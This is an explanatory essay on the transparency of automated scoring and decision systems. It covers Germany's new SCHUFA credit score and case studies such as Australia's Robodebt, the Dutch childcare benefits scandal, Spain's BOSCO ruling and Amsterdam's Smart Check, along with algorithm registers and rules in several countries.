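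In September 2026, the broadcaster NDR and the newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung* reported that SCHUFA was offering other models alongside its new score, some of them more complex. One is a separate score for mortgages, according to Hesse. Rhein-Zeitung's *Schufa verteidigt neuen Score gegen Kritik an Intransparenz* (2026) reports that companies can get additional credit data on request, and that SCHUFA rejected the charge that it was less transparent than it claimed.

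### "What does my flat have to do with my finances?"

A person asked this at a consumer advice centre in Hesse five weeks after the launch. *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), an analysis by vzbv, the federation of German consumer organisations, includes the case. It examines detailed accounts of problems that people brought to advice centres between March and May 2026. The analysis is qualitative, and advisers recorded these cases because they were striking, so it cannot show how common such problems are.

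Many of the people knew the criteria and objected to them. Someone who regularly compared prices lost points for changing providers. Another had never needed a credit card, and asked whether living on credit for longer was supposed to be better. A man with over 300,000 euros available and no debts scored 695, which is only "acceptable". The table doesn't include savings or income, so his money couldn't raise his score.

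SCHUFA gives a statistical answer to the question about the flat, saying that people who have lived at an address for only a short time are more likely to get into payment difficulties. It gives no figures or reason for this. The answer explains why the criterion is in the model but doesn't justify using it against a particular person. A tenant who has moved three times and always paid her rent cannot rebut it, because the criterion counts only the date of her last move.

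SCHUFA justifies its treatment of mortgages by saying that banks examine borrowers especially thoroughly before granting one, and usually require stable finances. People can assess that argument, and may object that this treatment favours those who could afford a home in the first place. SCHUFA also argues that a credit card is a sign of a bank's trust, and that only time can show whether the customer deserves it.

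SCHUFA has a better answer to complaints that comparing offers lowers the score. Several inquiries of the same kind within 28 days count as one, and the first inquiry from outside banking doesn't reduce the score. SCHUFA says that inquiries now make up around 20% of the score, compared with 40% of the old score for banks. The published points support this, since the two criteria for inquiries account for 216 of the 999 points. But someone who opens a current account in spring and another in autumn still loses 73 points.

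Younger people complained too. A 22-year-old objected that SCHUFA was treating ordinary features of his age as risks. Age isn't a criterion, but no 22-year-old can have a 15-year-old credit card. A 22-year-old with a four-year-old bank account, no card, no loans, no recent inquiries and a verified identity would still score 831 points, which is outstanding, if he had lived at the same address for 20 years. Moving out of his parents' home would lower his score to 737, which is good. SCHUFA counters that two-thirds of people aged 18 to 25 have a good or outstanding score, according to Jäger. Both sides can be right, because people lose points for moving and opening accounts, which young adults do a lot.

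SCHUFA advises people to pay bills on time, take out one large loan instead of several small ones, and choose financial products they can keep for a long time. Some people in vzbv's cases already felt forced to plan their contracts around the score. Keeping an expensive bank account to earn points doesn't make anyone better at paying bills. If many people did this, account age would also become less predictive, as easily faked features did in the simulations by König and colleagues.

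Other cases concerned SCHUFA's handling of requests. One man asked for information and a correction in early April and had received no reply by early May. Another disputed the recorded age of his address. SCHUFA would correct it only if he paid for an official certificate of registration, and didn't tell him where the wrong date had come from. Up to 94 points were at stake, and he needed to know who had supplied the date far more than he needed the table.

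People also asked why their score had fallen when nothing in their lives had changed. They can't work this out from the new table, because the fall also depends on the old formula, which SCHUFA never published.

### How far the courts caused the reform

SCHUFA says it reformed its score because the previous generation of scores dated from 2016, small loans and comparison websites had since become more common, and people wanted more control over their data. Huertas notes that SCHUFA describes its greater transparency as voluntary, while commentators think the European rulings made it practically unavoidable.

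The timeline gives both sides some support. According to BIIA, SCHUFA's chief executive, Tanja Birkholz, began making its procedures more open soon after she took office. In October 2022, more than a year before the first judgment, SCHUFA launched a free simulator that showed which factors influence a score. The Paypers' *Schufa launches score simulator for credit rating transparency* (2022) describes the simulator as partly a reaction to a report on consumer-friendly scoring. But according to Mondaq, the German cases that led to the judgment had begun in 2021 and 2022, so SCHUFA may already have been preparing to lose in court.

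SCHUFA announced the new scoring model in May 2024, five months after that judgment. The 2025 judgment on explanations came too late to prompt the reform, but it gave the company another reason to finish it.

Neither judgment required a score with twelve criteria or a published table. SCHUFA could have kept its old model and explained individual results on request, as the Court expected Dun & Bradstreet to do. Most likely, the courts made a secret score riskier and more expensive to defend, and SCHUFA, which was already moving towards openness, then chose to simplify the model. Litigation has continued since the launch. In October, Hartmann (2026) reported in *Schufa* that Germany's Federal Court of Justice was hearing a case about the score.

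### Section 37a

Parliament has since added Section 37a to the Federal Data Protection Act, as part of the law that implements the EU's new Consumer Credit Directive. The section applies from November 2026 and is Germany's first comprehensive statutory basis for credit scoring. According to vzbv, it sets more specific requirements for transparency, for how understandable scores must be, and for which data companies may use. People still enforce their individual rights through the GDPR.

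Since 20 November, SCHUFA has had to disclose what influences its score most (Schaaf 2026, *Schufa*). For the new score, this duty adds little to what SCHUFA already publishes. It would be more useful for the old industry scores and the special models, whose points people can't look up.

In June, vzbv was not sure that the rules would reliably cover every score that companies buy from outside. It also asked how the law would stop companies from using characteristics that have nothing to do with payment, and how people in unusual circumstances could have their cases considered individually. The last question matters for the man with 300,000 euros, because a points table gives everyone with the same twelve values the same score. Only a person or a further rule can take his savings into account.

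vzbv's earlier paper, *Verbrauchergerechtes Bonitäts-Scoring*, called for a duty to inform people whenever a company reports a payment default about them. This would help Anna more than any disclosure of weights, because she would hear about the false entry before she applied for a loan. According to Huertas, SCHUFA plans to offer free notifications of a first negative entry through its account, but people would have to register.

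### The lender's own model

SCHUFA's score is only one factor in a lender's decision. Banks also look at income, other regular incoming payments and spending, and some have their own criteria for creditworthiness. Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Ist der neue Schufa-Score ungerecht gegenüber Jüngeren?* reports that regional banks use additional factors to assess customers.

Suppose Jonas applies for a loan and his bank feeds his score of 674 points into a black-box model, together with his salary and account history. If the bank refuses him, he can account for every point and still not know whether the score mattered. The bank may have wanted 700 points, or it may have refused him because he is on probation in his new job. His SCHUFA account doesn't show which reason applied, and improving his score would be wasted effort if the reason was his probation.

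A simpler public score could make this problem worse. If lenders find that its twelve criteria predict defaults less well than the old scores did, they have a reason to rely more on private models or SCHUFA's special scores. More of the complex scoring would then be done by lenders that don't publish their points, rather than by a bureau that does. To know why his bank refused him, Jonas would need both SCHUFA's table and the explanation that the Consumer Credit Directive entitles him to.

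## Automated decisions by public authorities

Someone whose government refuses her a benefit, or demands one back, has nowhere else to apply, whereas Jonas can try another bank if one refuses him. The authority can often deduct what it thinks she owes from later payments without first proving the debt in court.

The law requires more of public authorities. In most democracies, they must hear a person before deciding against her and must give reasons for the decision. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights includes both duties, along with access to one's own file, in a right to good administration. Spain's supreme court, the Tribunal Supremo, insisted in *Sentencia núm. 1119/2025* (2025) that good administration gives citizens rights they can enforce.

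A lender sets its own threshold for approving a loan, but a public authority has to apply the law. An accurate description of how the authority's program works may therefore be enough to show that its decisions are unlawful.

### Robodebt

Australia's "Robodebt" scheme ran from July 2015 to November 2019. It was a plan to recover supposed overpayments of benefits as far back as the financial year 2010–11, according to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry. A program compared the earnings people had reported to the welfare agency with their tax records. Benefits depended on earnings in each fortnight, but the tax records often gave only a yearly total. In the simplest case, the program filled the gap like this:

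assumed fortnightly income = yearly income / 26

Suppose a benefit pays 600 dollars a fortnight, minus 50 cents for every dollar earned above 100. A man earns 2,000 dollars a fortnight for half the year, then loses his job and claims the benefit for the other 13 fortnights. He has no income in that time, so he is entitled to the full 600. But his tax record shows 26,000 dollars for the year, and the program spreads this evenly over all 26 fortnights, at 1,000 dollars each. It calculates that he was entitled to only 150 dollars a fortnight and bills him for 13 × 450 = 5,850 dollars that he does not owe.

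Unlike in Anna's case, the data are correct but the rule is wrong. The Royal Commission found that averaging, as the scheme used it, was neither accurate nor lawful. The man's situation was common. According to an analysis of government data in The Conversation, two unemployment and youth benefits accounted for 75% of the people affected, and only 20 to 40% of recipients had earnings while on them.

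*Accountability and justice*, which called for the inquiry, estimates that the government raised 1.73 billion Australian dollars in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people. The government pursued about 381,000 of them for almost 752 million dollars, often through private debt collectors. A later government statement, Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, puts the number of victims at more than 500,000.

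The first letters asked people to confirm or correct their yearly income online. They did not clearly explain what the program would do with the figure if the recipient did not correct it, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman found in 2017 that they left out the phone number of the staff who could help. People often needed payslips that were several years old to disprove a debt.

Some people appealed and won. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that the first tier of the appeals tribunal rejected averaging in numerous decisions, yet the scheme continued. The tribunal did not publish those decisions. The department could have appealed to the second tier, which does publish its rulings, but it let the decisions stand. Each successful appeal therefore helped only the person who brought it.

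A test case in the Federal Court ended the practice in 2019. The New Daily (2023) reports that a settlement of 1.2 billion dollars followed in 2020, and also reports evidence that officials had ignored advice about the scheme's legality. Scott Morrison, then prime minister, apologised in June 2020. In September 2025, the government agreed to pay victims another 475 million dollars.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

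The Dutch tax authority pays parents childcare benefit in advance and checks later whether they were entitled to it. For years, it demanded the whole year's benefit back if a parent couldn't prove that she had paid her full share of the costs. Suppose childcare cost 10,000 euros, of which the state paid 8,000, and a mother could prove only 1,500 of her own 2,000. The tax authority would have demanded back all 8,000 euros, whereas a proportionate rule would have reduced her benefit by 5%, or 400 euros.

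From 2013, a model also gave applications a risk score, and staff examined the ones with the highest scores. Amnesty International reported in 2021 that the model treated foreign nationality as a sign of risk. It also found that even the staff who examined the applications saw the score but not what had caused it.

By 2025, the government had recognised about 40,000 parents as victims. Many had received demands for tens of thousands of euros with no reason they could understand or answer. When some asked for their files, they got pages that officials had largely blacked out.

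The Council of State, the highest administrative court, upheld the all-or-nothing rule until October 2019. By then, the National Ombudsman had criticised the treatment of one group of parents. A lawyer for some of those parents, two members of parliament and journalists from RTL Nieuws and Trouw had also spent years getting documents released. In 2020, the data protection authority found that the tax authority's use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory. The cabinet resigned in January 2021 after a parliamentary inquiry.

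A local explanation of the risk score could have exposed the use of nationality, but it would not have changed the repayment rule, under which a missing receipt led to a ruinous debt. Officials and judges had applied that rule for years without needing a model.

### Houston's teacher scores

The school district in Houston, Texas, employed more than 10,000 teachers and rated those in tested subjects with a program from the company SAS. The program compared the progress of a teacher's pupils in standardised tests with the state average, and the result placed the teacher in one of five categories. A teacher could lose her job because of a bad rating.

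Teachers learned their score and category but could not check the calculation, because SAS treated its method as a trade secret. The district did not check it either. Several teachers and their union sued. Their expert got restricted access to the program's code during the case but still could not reproduce the scores.

In May 2017, a federal judge let part of the lawsuit go ahead. Public employees with a protected job have a constitutional right to a fair procedure before they lose that job, and he thought a jury could find that the district had violated this right. Anything from a typing mistake to a fault in the code could make a score wrong, and the teachers had no way to find out. Correcting one score could also change other teachers' scores, since the program calculated them together. The judge rejected the claim that using the scores was irrational in itself.

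In October, the district agreed to stop using the scores to dismiss teachers as long as nobody could verify them. No one had shown that any particular score was wrong. The teachers won because they could not tell whether their scores were wrong. Anna couldn't use that argument against a private lender.

### BOSCO

Spain gives households in need a discount on their electricity bills. They apply to their power company, which enters their details into BOSCO, a program the energy ministry launched in November 2017. BOSCO checks whether the household qualifies and shows the company a green or a red flag. The Tribunal Supremo notes that the company simply passes this result on, and that Spain's data protection authority regards it as an automated decision under the GDPR.

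According to AlgorithmWatch's *Spain*, the program had helped approve nearly 1.5 million people by the end of 2018, and over half a million had been refused. The discount was worth 85 or 137 euros a year to people on low incomes. No one knows how many of the refusals were wrong.

Refused applicants usually learned just the result, because BOSCO gave a reason only when it could not complete the check. The Supreme Court accepted that a power company did not need to see why a customer failed the test, since the reason could reveal private information. But the ministry had given applicants no other way to find out why they were refused.

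Civio, a Spanish foundation that combines journalism with legal action, had built an online tool to help people apply. After dozens of calls from rejected applicants, it asked the ministry for BOSCO's documentation and code, according to Civio's *Being ruled through secret source code or algorithms should never be allowed* (2019). It received some of the documents, which showed that the program was turning down people who qualified. AlgorithmWatch gives the example of a widowed pensioner who applied on the basis of her income. If she earned too much, BOSCO would reject her without checking whether she qualified as a pensioner instead.

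This is a simple mistake, and a one-sentence explanation might have revealed it. If the refusal had included the reason "Your income is above the limit", the pensioner or someone advising her could have replied that the limit didn't apply to her.

### The ruling on BOSCO's source code

Civio wanted the code as well, to confirm what callers had told it and to look for further errors. In February 2019, Spain's transparency council ordered the ministry to release the technical specification and test results but not the code. Two courts agreed with the council. They held that copyright protected the code and that publishing it would help attackers find weaknesses and perhaps get into the tax and social security databases.

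The Supreme Court overturned these decisions on 11 September 2025. It reasoned as follows:

1. The state does own the copyright in BOSCO, but this doesn't automatically defeat a request for access. A court has to weigh the harm from disclosure against the public interest.
2. The state had not described the security risks well enough. Developers can foresee such risks and design for them, and outside readers can also find weaknesses early. Spain had itself published the code of its Covid contact-tracing app.
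3. BOSCO decides about a social right without giving reasons. This makes errors harder to spot, and because the program is automatic, it repeats each error in every similar case.
4. A description of what the program is supposed to do is not enough. Only the algorithm shows whether its instructions match the law.

The fourth step goes further than the EU Court of Justice did in the case of CK and her phone contract, where the court held that a complex formula was not a sufficient explanation. Both rulings can be right, because CK needed an answer about her own score, while the Spanish court was deciding what Civio, an organisation with programmers and lawyers, may inspect to test the system on the public's behalf.

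The court said only that transparency may "sometimes" require access to the code, so another authority can still argue that its case is different. It also did not decide whether any applicant should have had the discount. Susana de la Sierra explains in *El caso BOSCO ante la Sala Tercera del Tribunal Supremo* (El Derecho) that people who want to challenge their own refusal have to use consumer law, because the final step is a private company's decision about a bill.

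Winning the case also didn't get Civio the code. Civio's *Management Report 2025* says the foundation was still waiting at the end of the year and planned to enforce the judgment in 2026. Civio had earlier counted 1,266 rulings by transparency bodies that Spanish authorities ignored between 2015 and March 2025.

Other authorities have been slow to learn from the case. In September 2026, the regional government of Galicia was refusing to share the model of an AI system that matches unemployed people with job offers. According to Civio's *La Comisión de transparencia gallega y la Xunta se niegan a compartir* (2026), the government argued that publishing the model would cost it its return on investment, and cited unspecified security problems of the kind the Supreme Court had already dismissed.

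Fixing the program won't get the discount to everyone who should have it. More than half of entitled households don't receive it, according to CostedeOportunidad's September 2026 analysis, *El bono social eléctrico*. Some of them never apply, so there is no refusal to explain to them.

### What code, reasons and error rates revealed

Access to the code mattered less in these cases than the fight over BOSCO might suggest. Civio found the first errors by reading the documentation. Robodebt's central fault can be stated in one line, and people could have objected to it if the letters had stated it. In Houston, an expert saw the code and still couldn't check a score. Code is most useful when a program is supposed to apply a published law, because a reader can then compare the two line by line. There is no such text for a model that has learned from data, and checking a person's score requires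 the data and a working copy of the program as well as the code.

Reasons would have helped individuals more. A Robodebt letter that said "We assumed that you earned the same amount every fortnight" would have told the man in the example what to dispute. But explaining a bad rule well does little to change it if the authority defends it. Dutch parents who knew why they had to repay everything still lost in court, and Australians who won at the tribunal didn't get the rule changed.

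Error rates can reveal what no letter to one person could. For a system that looks for fraud or overpayments, a useful figure is

wrongful flag rate = people flagged who did nothing wrong / all people who did nothing wrong

An authority can calculate this for each group, such as citizens and foreigners, and compare the results. To estimate how many unflagged people did nothing wrong, it has to investigate a random sample of them. None of the four authorities published such a figure while its system was in use.

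Elsewhere, outsiders have uncovered similar figures. In 2023, Dutch journalists found that students accused of cheating on their grants very often had a migration background. An agency had selected these students partly with a risk profile. The government apologised, and in November 2024 it set aside 61 million euros to compensate more than 10,000 students. In Britain, the Public Law Project, a legal charity, used a freedom of information request to obtain the work and pensions department's analysis of a model used to detect fraud in applications for benefit advances. The analysis showed differences by age, disability, marital status and nationality. A claimant under investigation could not have discovered these differences from her own file, however well the department explained her score.

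In three of the four main cases, somebody had collected many complaints before the fault became public. Civio received calls, the Dutch lawyer had a group of clients, and Australian legal centres saw many averaged debts. This supports Vredenburgh's proposal to give people free advocates, who can spot such patterns.

### Registers in the Netherlands and Britain

A public register of algorithms lists the systems that authorities use and who is responsible for them. The Dutch government opened its register in December 2022, and it passed 1,000 entries in 2025. An entry typically describes a system's purpose, data, legal basis and human oversight. Ministries have promised to register their important systems, but no general law yet requires every authority to do so.

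The number of entries in the register is a poor guide to how complete it is. In October 2024, the Netherlands Court of Audit reported that 70 central government organisations had disclosed 433 AI systems to it. Only 5% of these were in the register, and the organisations had not assessed the risks of more than half of the 433. Some of the systems were experiments or internal tools that did not need to be registered, so the 5% figure makes the failure look worse than it was. Still, the auditors had to ask the organisations directly to find out what was missing.

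In 2022, the same auditors inspected nine algorithms that Dutch authorities were using and found that six did not meet basic requirements, for example because of poor control over bias or access to data. Inspections can find such problems when a register might omit them, because a register relies on the authority's own description.

Britain has a standard form for describing algorithmic tools that significantly influence decisions about the public or deal with people directly. The government made it compulsory for central departments in February 2024. Only 33 completed forms were public by January 2025, according to parliament's Public Accounts Committee. Departments have published more since, but nobody outside government can say what share of their tools the forms cover, because there is no complete list of the tools.

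Neither register records whether anyone got a decision reversed, and I know of no case in which an entry led to a reversal. A register can still help a journalist or lawyer decide what to ask for. It helps the affected person less, because they first have to suspect that a program was involved. Asylum claimants in Britain, for instance, aren't told that a language model may have summarised their interview.

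### Canada's directive

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making has applied to new federal systems since April 2020. It covers systems that make administrative decisions or help officials make them, including those that follow simple written rules. Before using such a system, a department must answer a long questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, and publish the result.

The answers produce a score for the possible impact of the system, as a percentage of the maximum, and another for the measures the department has taken to reduce the risks. If the department earns at least 80% of the available points for these measures, it may deduct 15% from the impact score. The result determines the level:

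| Impact score | Level | Who may make the final decision |
|---|---|---|
| 0–25% | I | the program |
| 26–50% | II | the program |
| 51–75% | III | a person |
| 76–100% | IV | a person |

Departments must tell people in advance that they are using automation, explain decisions in a meaningful way and tell people how to challenge them. These duties increase with the level, and at the higher levels departments must include an explanation with every refusal.

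A system with an impact score of 55% is at level III, where a person must make the final decision. If the department has taken enough precautions, the deduction lowers the system to level II, which has no such requirement. That may be reasonable if the precautions work, but the department fills in the questionnaire itself, before the system has refused anyone.

Compliance has been hard to measure. In 2024, a research project led by Joanna Redden listed about 300 uses of AI in Canadian government, while the government had published fewer than 20 assessments. Many of the tools make no decisions about people and don't need an assessment, so the gap doesn't prove widespread violations. In November 2025, the government published its own register of more than 400 systems, which should make it easier to identify which assessments are missing.

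Departments complete the assessments in advance, so the assessments can't show whether the explanations change any decisions. To show this, the government would have to publish how many people challenged a decision under each system and how many succeeded.

### US federal rules for high-impact AI

The White House budget office set the current rules for US federal agencies' use of AI in April 2025, in memorandum M-25-21. AI counts as high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions with legal or similarly significant effects on people, such as access to a government benefit. Agencies must test a high-impact system before using it, assess its impact, monitor it, train its operators and keep people in control. They must also offer affected people a timely human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate.

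The memorandum doesn't give anyone a right to an explanation. Its March 2024 predecessor encouraged agencies to explain decisions against people when AI had contributed to them. It also required agencies to notify those people, but the 2025 version dropped this requirement. People can hardly ask for a review of an AI system's output if they don't know that a system was used, although other laws may still entitle them to reasons, as the Constitution did for Houston's teachers.

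Agencies publish yearly lists of their AI uses. The first list for 2024 had more than 1,700 entries, and agencies had marked 227 of them as affecting people's rights or safety. They had received extra time to bring 206 of those 227 into compliance with the rules then in force. The new memorandum gave agencies until April 2026 to meet the requirements for each system, stop using it or obtain a waiver. The lists describe systems and safeguards but don't include the number of decisions overturned on review.

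The American rules also exclude programs that only follow rules written by people. Robodebt's averaging formula and BOSCO would both fall outside them, and probably outside Article 86 of the EU AI Act too. Canada's directive would cover both. The Canadian definition makes more sense, because an authority can harm just as many people with a simple formula like Robodebt's division by 26 as with a neural network.

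### Amsterdam's explainable fraud model

Amsterdam tried to do better with Smart Check, a model meant to pick out welfare applications that needed closer investigation. Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw had access to the model and its test results, and published an account of the project in June 2025.

The city chose an "explainable boosting machine". Such a model learns a separate curve for each feature, showing how the score rises or falls with its value, and adds up the results. In simplified form,

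score = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

where b is a starting value and each f is one of the curves. Anyone with access can see how much each feature contributed, much as Jonas can with his SCHUFA points, but the curves can bend in ways that a points table with a few bands cannot. Smart Check used 15 features and left out nationality, sex and age.

Early tests showed that the model nevertheless wrongly flagged migrants more often than Dutch citizens. The developers gave the past cases different weights in training, and the difference largely disappeared. The city then tried the model on almost 1,600 real applications in 2023. This time, it wrongly flagged Dutch citizens and women more often. It also did no better than caseworkers at finding applications worth investigating.

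The city ended the project. The developers could read every curve in the model, but they learned how it would treat new applicants only by measuring its mistakes by group during the trial. A woman whom Smart Check wrongly flagged could have received a complete and faithful list of her 15 contributions without learning that the model made this mistake more often with women.
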